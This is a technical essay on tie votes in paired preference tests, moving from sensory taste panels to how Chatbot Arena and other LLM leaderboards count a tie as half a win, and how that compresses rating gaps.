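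### Identical pairs as a baseline

If people express preferences between identical samples, a tie rate means little until we know the rate for identical samples. In 2012 Ennis and Ennis proposed measuring this rate for each kind of product and called the result an "identicality norm". Lawless describes a similar precaution for tests that ask whether two samples are the same or different, where the tester must also find out how often people call two servings of one product different.

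The biscuit maker can use the norm to check whether people notice the change. Suppose identical biscuits, like the cigarettes, give 40 percent for each sample and 20 percent ties. If the butter and butter-free biscuits give the same result, there is no sign that anybody tastes the change. If everyone tastes it with a sensitivity of 1.5, and half like it while half dislike it, the model predicts 44 percent for each biscuit and 12 percent ties. The split is still even, but the drop in ties shows that people perceive a difference and disagree about it.

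The norm comes from a sample, so it is subject to chance. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. In a simplified example, 100 people taste an identical pair and another 100 taste the real pair. If the analyst compares the two tie rates as if the first were exact, a test designed to limit false alarms to 5 percent will give them about 17 percent of the time. Christensen and colleagues identified two other tests that worked well at ordinary sample sizes.

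A norm from one population can also mislead when applied to another. An analyst who applied the American norm for grapefruit juice to Japanese tasters would expect 24 percent ties from an identical pair but see only 9 percent. The shortfall would look like evidence that the tasters perceived a difference. Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony proposed a double test in *Be your own placebo* (2007), in which the expected frequencies come from the same people being tested.

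In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) considered eliminating anyone who expressed a preference between identical samples. With tie rates like those for potato chips, this would remove about 70 percent of the panel, including many people whose preferences between different samples were real.

### Choosing the best and finding the odd one

*Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992) describes an experiment in which people tasted three samples of water, two distilled and one from the tap. They chose the tap water as their favorite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one. If people had to notice a difference before they could have a preference, their preferences should have been less consistent than their identifications, because those who noticed nothing would choose at random and those who noticed a difference could still prefer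 either kind of water.

Thurstone's account of noisy impressions resolves the puzzle. Suppose tap water has the fuller taste, and a taster's impressions of fullness are 1.0 and 2.4 for the two distilled samples and 2.9 for the tap water. Someone who likes a full taste picks the tap water. Someone looking for the odd sample wrongly picks the one at 1.0, because 2.4 and 2.9 are close together. Choosing the fullest sample fails only if noise makes a distilled sample seem fuller than the tap water, while finding the odd one can also fail because noise makes the two distilled samples seem too different from each other.

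In a triangle test, tasters look for the odd sample among three. In a three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC) test, they choose the sample with the most of some named quality. A guesser has a one-in-three chance of being right in either test. The water experiment gave a sensitivity of about 1.5 from both tasks. At that value, the model predicts that 77 percent of people will succeed in a 3-AFC test and 51 percent in a triangle test, even with the same tasters and water. At a sensitivity of 1, a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding the difference needs about 16 tasters in the 3-AFC form and about 200 in the triangle form. Scientists still use the triangle test because it works when nobody knows in advance which quality has changed.

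Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, repeated the experiment and added conditions in which the preference question had the same structure as the task of finding the odd sample. In two of these conditions, preference lost its advantage. The form of the question therefore explained the earlier result, without assuming that preference is more sensitive than perception. In the best-fitting model, every taster had the same sensitivity but 25 percent preferred distilled water.

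When tasters disagree about which water they prefer, the two waters get closer in overall appeal and ratings, even though they are no harder to tell apart. In a simple pair with a sensitivity of 1.5, tap water would win 86 percent of votes if everyone preferred it, a gap of about 309 Elo points. If a quarter of tasters preferred distilled water, tap water would win 68 percent and the gap would fall to about 129 points.

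Changing the question may sometimes change sensitivity itself. In *Feelings as a basis for discrimination* (2007), regular milk drinkers told milk samples apart better in an "authenticity test" than in an analytical test. The comparison used sensitivities, which are supposed to allow for differences in the decision rule, but the calculation for the authenticity test was new, so I would put less weight on this result than on the water experiments.

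### Guessers dilute a preference

Market researchers often use a simpler picture, in which some people can tell the products apart and everyone else guesses. Let $D$ be the proportion of discriminators and $\pi$ the share of them who prefer A. Guessers split evenly, so A's share of all the votes is

$$D\pi + \frac{1-D}{2}.$$

The preference margin is $\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}$ among discriminators and $D$ times that in the whole panel. If 80 percent of discriminators prefer A, their votes alone give a gap of 241 Elo points. In a panel where 40 percent of people can discriminate, A wins 62 percent of the votes and the gap is 85 points. With 20 percent discriminators, A wins 56 percent and the gap is 42 points.

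Repeating the test can separate the two groups. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares two ways to do this, each using eight samples per person. The first is four paired comparisons, and the second is two triangle tests followed by one paired comparison. Someone who is guessing has a one-in-eight chance of picking the same product in all four pairs, and a one-in-nine chance of getting both triangle tests right.

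In a hypothetical test, 100 tasters each judge the same two products four times. Twenty-one choose A every time, nine choose B every time and the other 70 switch between them. If discriminators, the people who can tell the products apart, always choose the same one, these results fit a panel of 20 discriminators and 80 guessers. About ten of the guessers will have been consistent by luck, five for each product. Subtracting them leaves 16 discriminators who prefer A and four who prefer B, so 80 percent of discriminators prefer A. A single round of voting would have shown only 56 percent of the whole panel choosing A.

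Arena could not easily copy this method, because its visitors write their own prompts and seldom judge the same pair of answers twice. The method also assumes a sharp line between discriminators and guessers, and the water experiments are evidence against that assumption. At a sensitivity of 1.5, correcting for guessing gives 26 percent discriminators in the triangle test and 65 percent in 3-AFC, even though the tasters are no different. A "proportion of discriminators" therefore means little unless readers know which test produced it.

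### Whether to force a choice

In difference tests, people who can't tell the products apart usually have to guess. Lawless writes that tasters are not allowed to answer "I can't tell", and that most practitioners also dislike a "no preference" option in preference tests because it complicates the analysis, though some advertising claims require one. A guide from ASTM, a standards organisation, covers preference tests with and without that option.

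One argument for forcing a choice is that cautious judges have some sense of which item is better even when they call a tie. The threshold model implies that if the most cautious panel in the earlier table had to choose, about 66 percent of its tied votes would go to the better item, compared with 56 percent for the panel with a threshold of 0.5. The argument is believable because the water drinkers' preferences were more consistent than their attempts to find the odd sample.

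Forced choice also removes the threshold's effect on the result. Both panels would give the better item 76 percent of their votes, so the researcher could compare them directly. This seems the stronger argument for forced choice when the size of a gap matters, since thresholds vary so much between countries and answer sheets.

*Taste Tests*, an article on methods for the food industry, identifies guessing as the main threat to reliability because it mixes random answers with real discrimination and preference. The article proposes changes that make a lucky guess much less likely but may make the task somewhat harder.

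Forced guesses can weaken a test even when they are slightly better than chance, because a vote that is right 56 percent of the time counts as much as a confident one. Suppose the real difference is small and the threshold is the one for potato chips, which produces 30 percent ties on identical samples. The threshold model implies that a forced-choice test needs about 23 percent more tasters than a test that allows ties and excludes them from the comparison. Forced choice needs fewer tasters only when nearly four in five votes would be ties. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which isn't true of real panels, but it shows that more decisive votes don't necessarily provide more information.

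So the better ballot depends on the purpose. A tie option can help show that a small difference exists, while forced choice measures the gap in a way that doesn't depend on how cautious people are.

### Showing that a difference is small

The biscuit maker hopes to find that people can't taste the cheaper fat, but an ordinary test that finds no significant difference is poor evidence of this. Lawless points out that such a result may come from similar products, too few judges or careless testing. The panel of ten in the worked example found no significant difference, yet its results were compatible with a win rate of 91 percent.

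Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two products are similar. The researcher states the largest acceptable difference, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. For a preference, the limits might be win rates of 45 and 55 percent, or about 35 Elo points either way. The usual procedure tests against each limit separately at the 5 percent level, which is the same as checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval fits between them. If 40 tasters split 21 to 19, the interval runs from about 40 to 65 percent, which is too wide to establish equivalence. A 510 to 490 split among 1,000 tasters gives an interval from 48.4 to 53.6 percent, so the products are equivalent within the stated limits.

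The limit depends on how large a difference the company is prepared to accept, which statistics can't determine. The company has to set the limit before it sees the votes, because otherwise it could choose one that the data happen to satisfy.

Equivalence in preference would still not reassure the biscuit maker, because two groups with opposite tastes can produce an even split. The company needs to set a limit on the share of people who can taste the change. If that limit is 20 percent, a triangle test has to show that fewer than about 47 percent of people pick the odd biscuit. With 35 correct answers from 100 tasters, the upper limit of the estimate is about 43 percent, so the new recipe passes. With 14 correct from 40, the same share, the upper limit is just over 47 percent, so the recipe fails. In an ordinary difference test, neither result would be significantly better than guessing.

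The choice of tasters matters as much as their number. Lawless notes that practised employees may detect differences most consumers would miss, and that an unscreened consumer panel is more likely to miss a real difference but better reflects what the public can perceive. Two chatbots could likewise pass an equivalence test judged by the public but fail one judged by graduate students who check the facts.

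## How Chatbot Arena came to count a tie as half a win, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena took its treatment of ties from chess, where a draw gives each player half a point. The site opened in spring 2023 with Elo ratings, which change after every vote:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $E_A$ is A's expected score under the current ratings, $S_A$ is its actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie) and $K$ scales the rating change. If A leads B by 100 points, its expected score is 0.64. A's rating then falls by $0.64K$ points if it loses and by $0.14K$, about a fifth as much, if it ties. B gains whatever A loses, so a tie between models with different ratings brings those ratings closer together.

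Voters who didn't pick a winner could press "tie" or "both are bad". LMSYS explained in 2024 that both buttons were for people who were unsure, though a voter could also keep chatting until one model did better. The early code gave 0.5 for either button. In *Human level representation?*, a thread opened by a user called ehalit on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, people quoted that code and asked why two buttons did the same thing. One of them suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI, which would get its own line on the leaderboard. This would have kept the distinction between equally good and equally useless answers, which the half-win rule discards.

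### Half a win in the Bradley-Terry fit

The early Elo ratings varied a lot, partly because they depended on the order of the votes. LMSYS had been shuffling the votes 1,000 times to get stable figures. In December 2023, it switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. The model doesn't account for ties, so LMSYS kept the rule it had used for the Elo ratings and counted each tie as half a win.

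The software needed a trick to do this. LMSYS used a standard logistic regression program, which accepts only wins and losses as outcomes. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, describes the solution. The code copied every vote. Both copies of a decisive vote stayed as they were, while one copy of a tie became a win for A and the other a win for B. Doubling all the data does not change which ratings fit best, so the result is the same as giving each tie the value 0.5 directly. A tie then adds

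$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\beta_B - \beta_A)$$

to the log-likelihood, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This expression is largest when the two ratings are equal, so every tie is evidence for a gap of zero.

The rule also changes what the ratings predict. Maximum likelihood fitting sets the ratings so that each model's expected score equals its actual score, which is now its wins plus half its ties. In the earlier example, with 45 votes for A, 30 for B and 25 ties, the 53-point gap predicts a score of 57.5 percent for A, although A wins only 45 percent of the votes.

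At the launch, LMSYS published a comparison of predicted and observed win rates, but the observed rates left out tied battles. If the ratings counted a tie as half a win, as the early code did, the predicted rates should have been closer to 50 percent than the observed ones, even with a perfect rating model.

Other leaderboards copied the rule. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to compare answers to questions about scientific literature, then duplicated the votes and split the ties as LMSYS had. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with buttons for "both good" and "both bad", each counted as 0.5. Evalica, a general ranking library, uses the same value by default in its *Bradley Terry* function. By June 2026, Kargi and Salinas (2026) could refer to the rule as the Chatbot Arena convention in *From Uncertain Judgments to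 Calibrated Rankings*.

### What the current code does with "both are bad"

Arena now computes its leaderboards with a package called Arena-Rank. LMArena says the package implements the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features such as answer length, and does not mention a separate model for ties. LMArena's example for the package loads 140,000 votes and passes the column of results straight to the fit. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists the column's four possible values as model_a, model_b, tie and both_bad.

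A Bradley-Terry fit needs one number for each vote, and the package's public description doesn't give the number for the last two values. It is almost certainly 0.5 for both. Clayton's rewrite of the older code filled the whole column with 0.5, then replaced it for votes that named a winner.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same data for research on measurement, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. That makes sense if the score is meant to measure whether a model satisfied the user. It doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the two chatbots' scores from each vote to add up to 1. After a "both bad" vote, they would add up to 0.

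A tie on Arena also affects the next comparison. If the user continues the conversation after voting, two new models take over. After a decisive vote, both receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen, so their next answers may differ simply because their contexts do. About 70 percent of the votes in LMArena's data were the first in their session, so this can affect only a minority of votes.

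### How much ties shrink the margin

Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of all votes that A and B win, so that the tie rate is $T = 1 - a - b$. Under the half-win rule, A's score is $a + T/2$ and its margin over 50 percent is

$$a + \frac{T}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Among decisive votes, the margin is

$$\frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2(1-T)}.$$

The half-win margin is therefore exactly $1-T$ times the margin among decisive votes, whatever people's reasons for calling ties.

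Leaderboards that use the same rule can therefore show quite different gaps for the same preference. Of the 20,832 votes that Zhao and colleagues collected, 11 percent were ties (1,746) or "both bad" (587). In large samples of Chatbot Arena's votes, the share has been over a third. If one model wins 60 percent of decisive votes on both sites, the gap without ties is 70 points. The half-win rule reduces it to about 62 points with 11 percent ties and about 45 with 35 percent.

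### One gap of 100 points

How the half-win gap compares with the forced-choice gap, as opposed to the gap from decisive votes, depends on which tie model is correct.

Let $\delta$ be the forced-choice gap on the log-odds scale, which is the difference between the two log strengths in both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's. Let $T$ be the tie rate for equally strong items, and suppose $\delta$ is small. Near an even match, a Bradley-Terry gap is four times the margin, so a forced choice would give A a margin of $\delta/4$.

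In Davidson's model the decisive votes have the same odds as a forced choice, so their margin is also $\delta/4$. The half-win rule multiplies this margin by $1-T$, which converts back to a gap of $(1-T)\delta$.

In Rao and Kupper's model, A wins with a probability of $\sigma(\delta - \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the tie threshold. At parity this probability is $(1-T)/2$. The slope of the logistic function at height $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which here is

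$$\frac{1-T}{2}\cdot\frac{1+T}{2} = \frac{1-T^2}{4}.$$

A small lead of $\delta$ raises A's share by $\delta$ times this slope and lowers B's share by the same amount. The half-win margin is half the difference between the shares, or $(1-T^2)\delta/4$, which converts to a gap of $(1-T^2)\delta$. Dropping the ties divides the margin by $1-T$, which gives a gap of $(1+T)\delta$.

The table assumes a forced-choice gap of 100 Elo points and a tie rate of 35 percent at parity. It gives exact values instead of the small-gap approximations, and adds Glenn and David's threshold model.

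| Tie model | A wins | B wins | Ties | Gap under the half-win rule | Gap with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 42.2% | 23.7% | 34.1% | 65 points | 100 points |
| Rao and Kupper | 46.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% | 88 points | 134 points |
| Glenn and David | 46.2% | 20.8% | 33.0% | 90 points | 138 points |

If Davidson's model is right, the half-win rule understates the forced-choice gap by about a third, and dropping ties removes the error. If there is a tie threshold, dropping ties makes the error larger, because the half-win rule understates the gap by only about a tenth, while dropping ties overstates it by more than a third.

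Calling a leaderboard compressed is therefore meaningless without naming the reference. The half-win gap is about a third smaller than the gap in decisive votes in every row, and 35, 12 or 10 percent smaller than the gap under a forced choice. Another possible reference is the judgments of the Berkeley graduate students who checked facts. The gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo was 25 to 45 percent smaller in the public's votes than in the students' judgments, for reasons that may have had little to do with ties.

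In Arena's two lists from November 2026, first and tenth place are 29 points apart with ties counted and 36 points apart without them. If tie rates were uniform, the ratio of those gaps would imply that about 19 percent of votes were ties. The forced-choice gap would then be 36 points under Davidson's model and 30 under Rao and Kupper's, the latter about one point more than the gap with ties counted. This calculation is rough because tie rates vary between pairs.

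Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge battles between 55 models from Arena's data, and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The judges' ratings put the models in mostly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but they differed from the human ones by 28 to 63 points on average and spread the models too far apart.

Kargi and Salinas blamed the usual fit, which treats narrow and large wins alike. A judge that scores two answers 9 and 8 produces the same full win as one that scores them 8 and 2. They replaced each win with a probability based on the difference in scores, so that a narrow win might count as 0.6. Like the half-win rule, this shrinks the gaps by using values closer to 0.5. With this change, the average error fell to 17.9 points for the method they recommend. They took the human scale as correct, so they considered the judges'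 gaps inflated. A developer who trusted the judges more could say instead that the human gaps were compressed.

### Order and significance

If the tie rate at parity is the same for every pair, the half-win rule shrinks all the gaps by nearly the same proportion and leaves the models in the same order. With 35 percent ties at parity, a forced-choice gap of 400 points becomes 255 under Davidson's model and 365 under Rao and Kupper's. These are 64 and 91 percent of the original gap, close to the 65 and 88 percent in the 100-point example.

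One might still worry that smaller gaps are harder to tell from luck. They aren't, because the random error shrinks too. A tie contributes a score of exactly 0.5, which is in the middle of the range and adds almost no scatter when the models are close. For $n$ votes near an even match, the standard error of the half-win score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-T}}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

while the standard error of the win rate among the $n(1-T)$ decisive votes is

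$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n(1-T)}}.$$

Counting ties as half a win, rather than counting only decisive votes, multiplies both the margin and its error by $1-T$. The ratio of margin to error, which determines statistical significance, is therefore unchanged.

Suppose 1,000 votes split into 450 for A, 300 for B and 250 ties. Dropping the ties gives a gap of 70 points, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 25. Counting each tie as half a win gives a gap of 53 points, plus or minus 19. Either way, A's lead is about 5.6 standard errors.

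This works only if the interval reflects the scatter in the votes. Ties reduce that scatter, so a formula that treated each vote as a coin flip would make the intervals too wide, by about 24 percent if 35 percent of votes were ties. Treating the duplicated votes as independent would make the intervals too narrow, because it would double the apparent amount of evidence. LMSYS avoided both problems. Its older code resampled the original votes before copying them, and in 2024 it adopted a "sandwich" estimate, which takes the scatter from the data. Since July 2025 the site has used a closed-form calculation of this kind, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the resulting intervals closely match those from resampling.

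### Pairs with different tie rates

The half-win rule can distort a ranking when some pairs tie more often than others for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap.

Suppose voters compare model A with model C, and model B with C, but never A with B. A wins 60 percent of its decisive votes, but half of all its votes are ties, perhaps because A and C tend to write nearly identical answers. B wins 58 percent of its decisive votes, and only a tenth of all its votes are ties.

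| Lead over C | A (50% ties) | B (10% ties) | Higher-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 35 points | 50 points | B |
| Ties dropped, or Davidson's model | 70 points | 56 points | A |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 47 points | 51 points | B |

In the last two rows, each pair has its own tie parameter. The two models rank A and B in opposite orders from the same votes. The half-win rule gives the same order as Rao and Kupper's model here, but it overstates the gap, putting B ahead by 15 points instead of 4.

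Whether B should rank first depends on what the reader wants to know. For someone choosing a model to replace C, the half-win result reflects the smaller benefit of switching to A, which makes no noticeable difference half of the time. Someone who wants to know which model people would prefer if they had to choose needs either a forced choice or a tie model they have reason to believe.

On a real leaderboard, A and B would meet each other and dozens of other models, and the fit would average over all of these battles. Averaging dilutes the effect of one unusual pair, but not the effect of a model that ties unusually often with everybody. All of that model's gaps shrink, and its rating moves towards the ratings of its opponents. This lowers the rating of a leading model and raises the rating of one near the bottom.

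The prompts can cause the same problem. If two models both fail at a very hard task, a vote of "both are bad" counts as half a win for each. A model that gets many impossible prompts would therefore look closer to its rivals than one that gets easier prompts. Arena assigns models to battles at random, which should keep the mix of prompts similar for models on the site at the same time, but can't do so for models that were there in different years.

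### Which votes count, and shared ranks

Arena has changed several other rules since 2023. Only votes that people cast before seeing the models' names affect the ratings. In July 2025 the site strengthened two filters. One thins out very common prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4 percent of votes. In September 2025 the site began to exclude people whose voting looked statistically abnormal, to remove arbitrary votes. Such votes narrow the measured gaps, as guesses do on a taste panel, so this filter should widen the gaps slightly.

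A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the list, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Because some models appear in far more battles than others, the fit gives more weight to votes from rarer battles, which widens the confidence intervals. When Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, it warned that more models would share a rank.

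A shared rank has nothing to do with tied votes. In 2024 LMSYS gave each model the rank

$$1 + \text{the number of models whose interval lies entirely above its own}.$$

If the intervals of the top three models overlapped, all three ranked first. Scale AI used this rule in September 2025, when four models shared third place on its list with scores between 1,066 and 1,075.

Arena later gave every model a unique rank, based only on its score, and added a rank spread to show the uncertainty. The best rank in the spread follows the 2024 formula, so it is the same as the old shared rank. The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit lies above this model's lower limit.

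Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser standard than overlapping intervals. For example, three models might have intervals of 1,520 to 1,530, 1,515 to 1,525 and 1,510 to 1,518. The first model is clearly ahead of the third because its whole interval is higher. But the first has a rank spread of one to two and the third has a spread of two to three, so Arena calls them tied because both could be second.

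If all pairs of models tie at the same rate, counting a tie as half a win hardly affects any of this. The scores move closer together and the intervals shrink in proportion, so the same intervals overlap as before. A reader can therefore use the spread to judge whether one model is ahead of another without worrying about ties, but ties do affect the measured distance between them.

### Battles inside direct chats

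Most of Arena's early votes came from people who had chosen to compare two anonymous models. The site also lets people chat directly with a single model they choose. Early in 2026, Arena began an experiment called Battles in Direct. Arena (2026) told users in February that a battle would occasionally appear in a direct chat, and that the chat would resume after the vote. Arena says the experiment has turned 10 percent of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models since March. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May 2026, and Arena planned to add earlier votes from the experiment over the following month.

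People in direct chats can skip the vote, but Arena then discards the battle, so every direct-chat vote it counts is a win for one model. Arena still counts a tie in an ordinary battle as half a win, so the leaderboard now mixes votes on two different scales.

Arena found two biases in the new votes and corrected for both. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. LMArena had noticed something similar in 2025, when Gemini models lost less ground in later rounds of a conversation if the previous answer came from another Gemini model. For each bias, Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula, roughly

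$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ marks a direct-chat battle and $x_2$ shows whether either model shares a company with the earlier context. These terms shift the odds towards one side. They do not multiply $\beta_A - \beta_B$, so they can't correct for a difference in scale between the two kinds of votes.

The size of the effect depends on what people do when they would otherwise have called a tie. The direct chats give the gap from decisive votes if people skip, and the forced-choice gap if they pick a side. Under Davidson's model the two gaps are equal. The table continues the example of a 100-point forced-choice gap with 35 percent ties at parity, and shows the gap on the combined leaderboard.

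| Direct-chat share of counted votes | Davidson | Rao and Kupper, if people skip | Rao and Kupper, if people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 points | 88 points | 88 points |
| 10% | 68 points | 93 points | 89 points |
| 20% | 72 points | 97 points | 90 points |
| 50% | 82 points | 111 points | 94 points |

Arena's announcement does not give the share of votes that come from direct chat. Ten percent of direct-chat sessions could be a small or a large part of all votes, depending on how many people use direct chat. If direct chat supplied 20 percent of votes, the gap would grow by 3 to 11 percent without any change in the models or the voters. That is a small effect for two models a few points apart, but it matters when comparing the leaderboard's spread in 2025 with its spread in late 2026.

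The gaps between models could also really be wider in direct-chat battles. Arena reports that these battles involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Strong models may have a larger lead over weak ones on such prompts. This effect cannot be separated from the arithmetic effect of ties in the combined ratings. Arena could separate the two by comparing both kinds of battles on similar prompts, first with all votes and then without the ties from the ordinary battles.

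Skipping makes the comparison harder. Scale AI's site also puts battles inside ongoing chats, but its users decide whether to take part before they see either answer, so their decision can't depend on how similar the answers are. If Arena's users skip after reading both answers, they will probably skip most often when they see little difference, and Arena would lose the votes that show how often users can't choose between two models. Publishing the skip rate for each pair of models would restore some of that information, and a separate scale factor for direct-chat battles would keep the ratings comparable over time.

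## What a tied vote means, 2024 to 2026

The half-win rule treats every tie as evidence that two models are equally good. Voters may mean something else by a tie, and since 2024 several groups have checked the rule against the votes. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the groups count different votes as ties.

### Two buttons, three tie rates

Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 chatbots that Chatbot Arena had collected by September 2024, and reported that 20.4 percent were ties. The slides for their conference talk put the share at over a third. Both figures could be right, because Arena has two buttons that name no winner. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7 percent were ties and 17.0 percent were "both are bad", which gives three possible tie rates:

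| What counts as a tie | Tie rate |
|---|---|
| "Tie" only, as a share of all votes | 18.7% |
| "Tie" only, after removing "both are bad" votes | 22.5% |
| Both buttons | 35.7% |

The lower figure from Ameli and colleagues is close to the first two rows, and the higher one to the last. Data from their software are consistent with this. The *leaderbot* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the shares of wins, losses and ties for the top 20 chatbots. The three shares add up to about 100 percent for each chatbot, and ties make up 20 to 25 percent. If the data included "both are bad" votes, ties would probably be nearer a third, so those votes seem to be left out.

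Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, report 30 to 40 percent ties in each of three Arena datasets. They describe three possible outcomes (left, right or a draw), so they almost certainly combined the "tie" and "both bad" votes. Researchers who use the public data from LMArena (2025) can count ties with or without the "both bad" votes, but a search for scores of 0.5 in the Stanford version returns only the "tie" votes.

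The choice of tie rate matters when judging compression. If a tie counts as half a win, the margin is $1-T$ times the margin among decisive votes, where $T$ is the tie rate. That is 80 percent of the decisive margin at a tie rate of 20.4 percent and 64 percent at 35.7 percent. Arena's ratings very probably count both buttons as half a win, so 64 percent is the relevant figure.

### Pairs that tie unusually often

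In Rao and Kupper's model, the tie rate depends only on the gap between two chatbots and one threshold for the whole leaderboard, so pairs with equal gaps must tie equally often. Ameli and colleagues found that pairs with equal gaps tie at different rates. Among the top 25 chatbots, tie rates ranged from roughly 15 to 40 percent depending on the pair, and statistical models with a single tie parameter had errors above 10 percent on ties.

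Their remedy gives each pair its own threshold. With 129 chatbots there are 8,256 pairs, many of which have few votes or none, so they build the thresholds from a small set of numbers for each chatbot:

$$\eta_{ij} = \sum_k \left(g_{ik}\,\phi_{jk} + \phi_{ik}\,g_{jk}\right).$$

The $\phi$ values are fixed in advance, and the fit estimates the $g$ values. If there is only one term and $\phi$ is the same for every chatbot, the threshold for a pair is the sum of two numbers, one for each chatbot, so a chatbot with a high number ties often with all the others.

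Voters don't know which chatbots they are judging, so they can't apply a stricter threshold to one pair than to another, and differences in tie rates between pairs have to come from the answers or the prompts. One possible cause, suggested by Thurstone's formula, is that two chatbots do well and badly on the same prompts. The perceived qualities of their answers are then correlated, so the perceived difference varies less. Suppose equal models tie in 25 percent of votes when there is no correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the perceived difference falls by 29 percent, and the same voters with the same threshold call a tie 35 percent of the time. A pair can therefore have a high tie rate because the models resemble each other, even if they aren't equally good.

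The extra parameters fit past votes better than they predict new ones. In a demonstration on the PyPI page, adding 128 tie parameters to Davidson's model reduces the average error on ties by 28 percent on the votes used to fit the model, but by 4 percent on votes held back from the fit. This result comes from a single split of the data, and Ameli and colleagues also tested larger versions, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting any one pair's threshold.

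The rankings hardly changed across the 30 variants that Ameli and colleagues fitted, some with no tie parameter and some with many. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between variants were all about 0.96 or higher, so any two variants disagreed about the order of at most about 2 percent of pairs of chatbots. The top places were the most stable. The variants fell into two groups according to whether they modelled the chatbots' noise and its correlations, and this made more difference than how they treated ties. The choice of tie model therefore matters little for identifying the leading chatbots, but it does matter for predicting how often two chatbots will tie.

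### Better predictions without ties

Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings improve when ties don't affect them. They went through each set of votes in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In one run a tie pulled the two ratings together, as in chess, and in the other it changed nothing. They still had to predict ties in both runs. For three of the four rating systems, they predicted a tie whenever the two expected scores were within a set distance of each other. The fourth has a built-in tie margin.

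Ignoring ties raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for a running version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7 percent for Glicko-2 (another chess system) and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox Live). For Bradley-Terry on votes about chatbots with web search, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. Predicting a tie every time would score 30 to 40 percent. Tang and colleagues concluded that ties mostly reflect the prompt and are poor evidence that two models are equally able.

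Another explanation for the gain is that each update moves a running rating by a step of size $K$, which slightly reduces the influence of all earlier votes. If ties count, they also reduce that influence, so at any moment the rating depends on fewer decisive votes.

For two close models this is easy to work out. Let $\delta$ be the gap among decisive votes, measured in log-odds, and let $K$ be small and in the same units. The running gap settles around an average and keeps fluctuating. The ratio of that average to the size of the fluctuations is about

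$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-T}{K}} \ \text{ if ties count as half a win,} \qquad \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{K}} \ \text{ if ties are ignored.}$$

At a tie rate of 35 percent, ignoring ties makes the ratio 24 percent larger, so the ratings are in the right order more often. Multiplying $K$ by $1-T$ and keeping the ties would have the same effect.

Tang and colleagues ran a control that skipped the same number of updates at random, whether or not they were ties. Accuracy barely changed, so having fewer updates does not explain the gain. But skipping updates at random doesn't change the mix of ties and decisive votes or the ratio above, so the control can't rule out the effect of forgetting.

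Their own results suggest that step size matters a good deal. By their formulas, Elo and running Bradley-Terry should differ only in units and step size when ties are ignored. Yet on the web-search votes, Bradley-Terry predicted the winner of decisive votes 65.1 percent of the time and Elo 61.9 percent. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the gain from ignoring ties, which was 1.2 points for Elo and 0.5 for Bradley-Terry.

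Arena now fits all the votes at once, so older votes don't lose influence, and counting a tie as half a win leaves the ratio of margin to error unchanged for close models. The experiment is good evidence about how to run an Elo rating, but it doesn't show that ties are uninformative in a fit like Arena's.

### Do close models tie more often?

The second experiment bears more directly on what ties mean. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37 percent more common for prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35 percent more common for the most objective prompts. Most of the other ratings made no significant difference, though the most subjective prompts had fewer ties.

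Tang and colleagues then sorted all 106,000 battles in their main dataset by the rating gap between the two models and divided them into groups by percentile. If a tie meant that two models were equally good, ties should have been more common where the gap was small. The risk ratio stayed close to 1 in every group except the tenth with the widest gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. They took this as further support for their view that ties have little to do with how close two models are.

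But the tie models of the 1960s and 1970s also predict that the tie rate barely changes when the gap between two AI models is small. The table uses an assumed tie rate of 35 percent for equal models.

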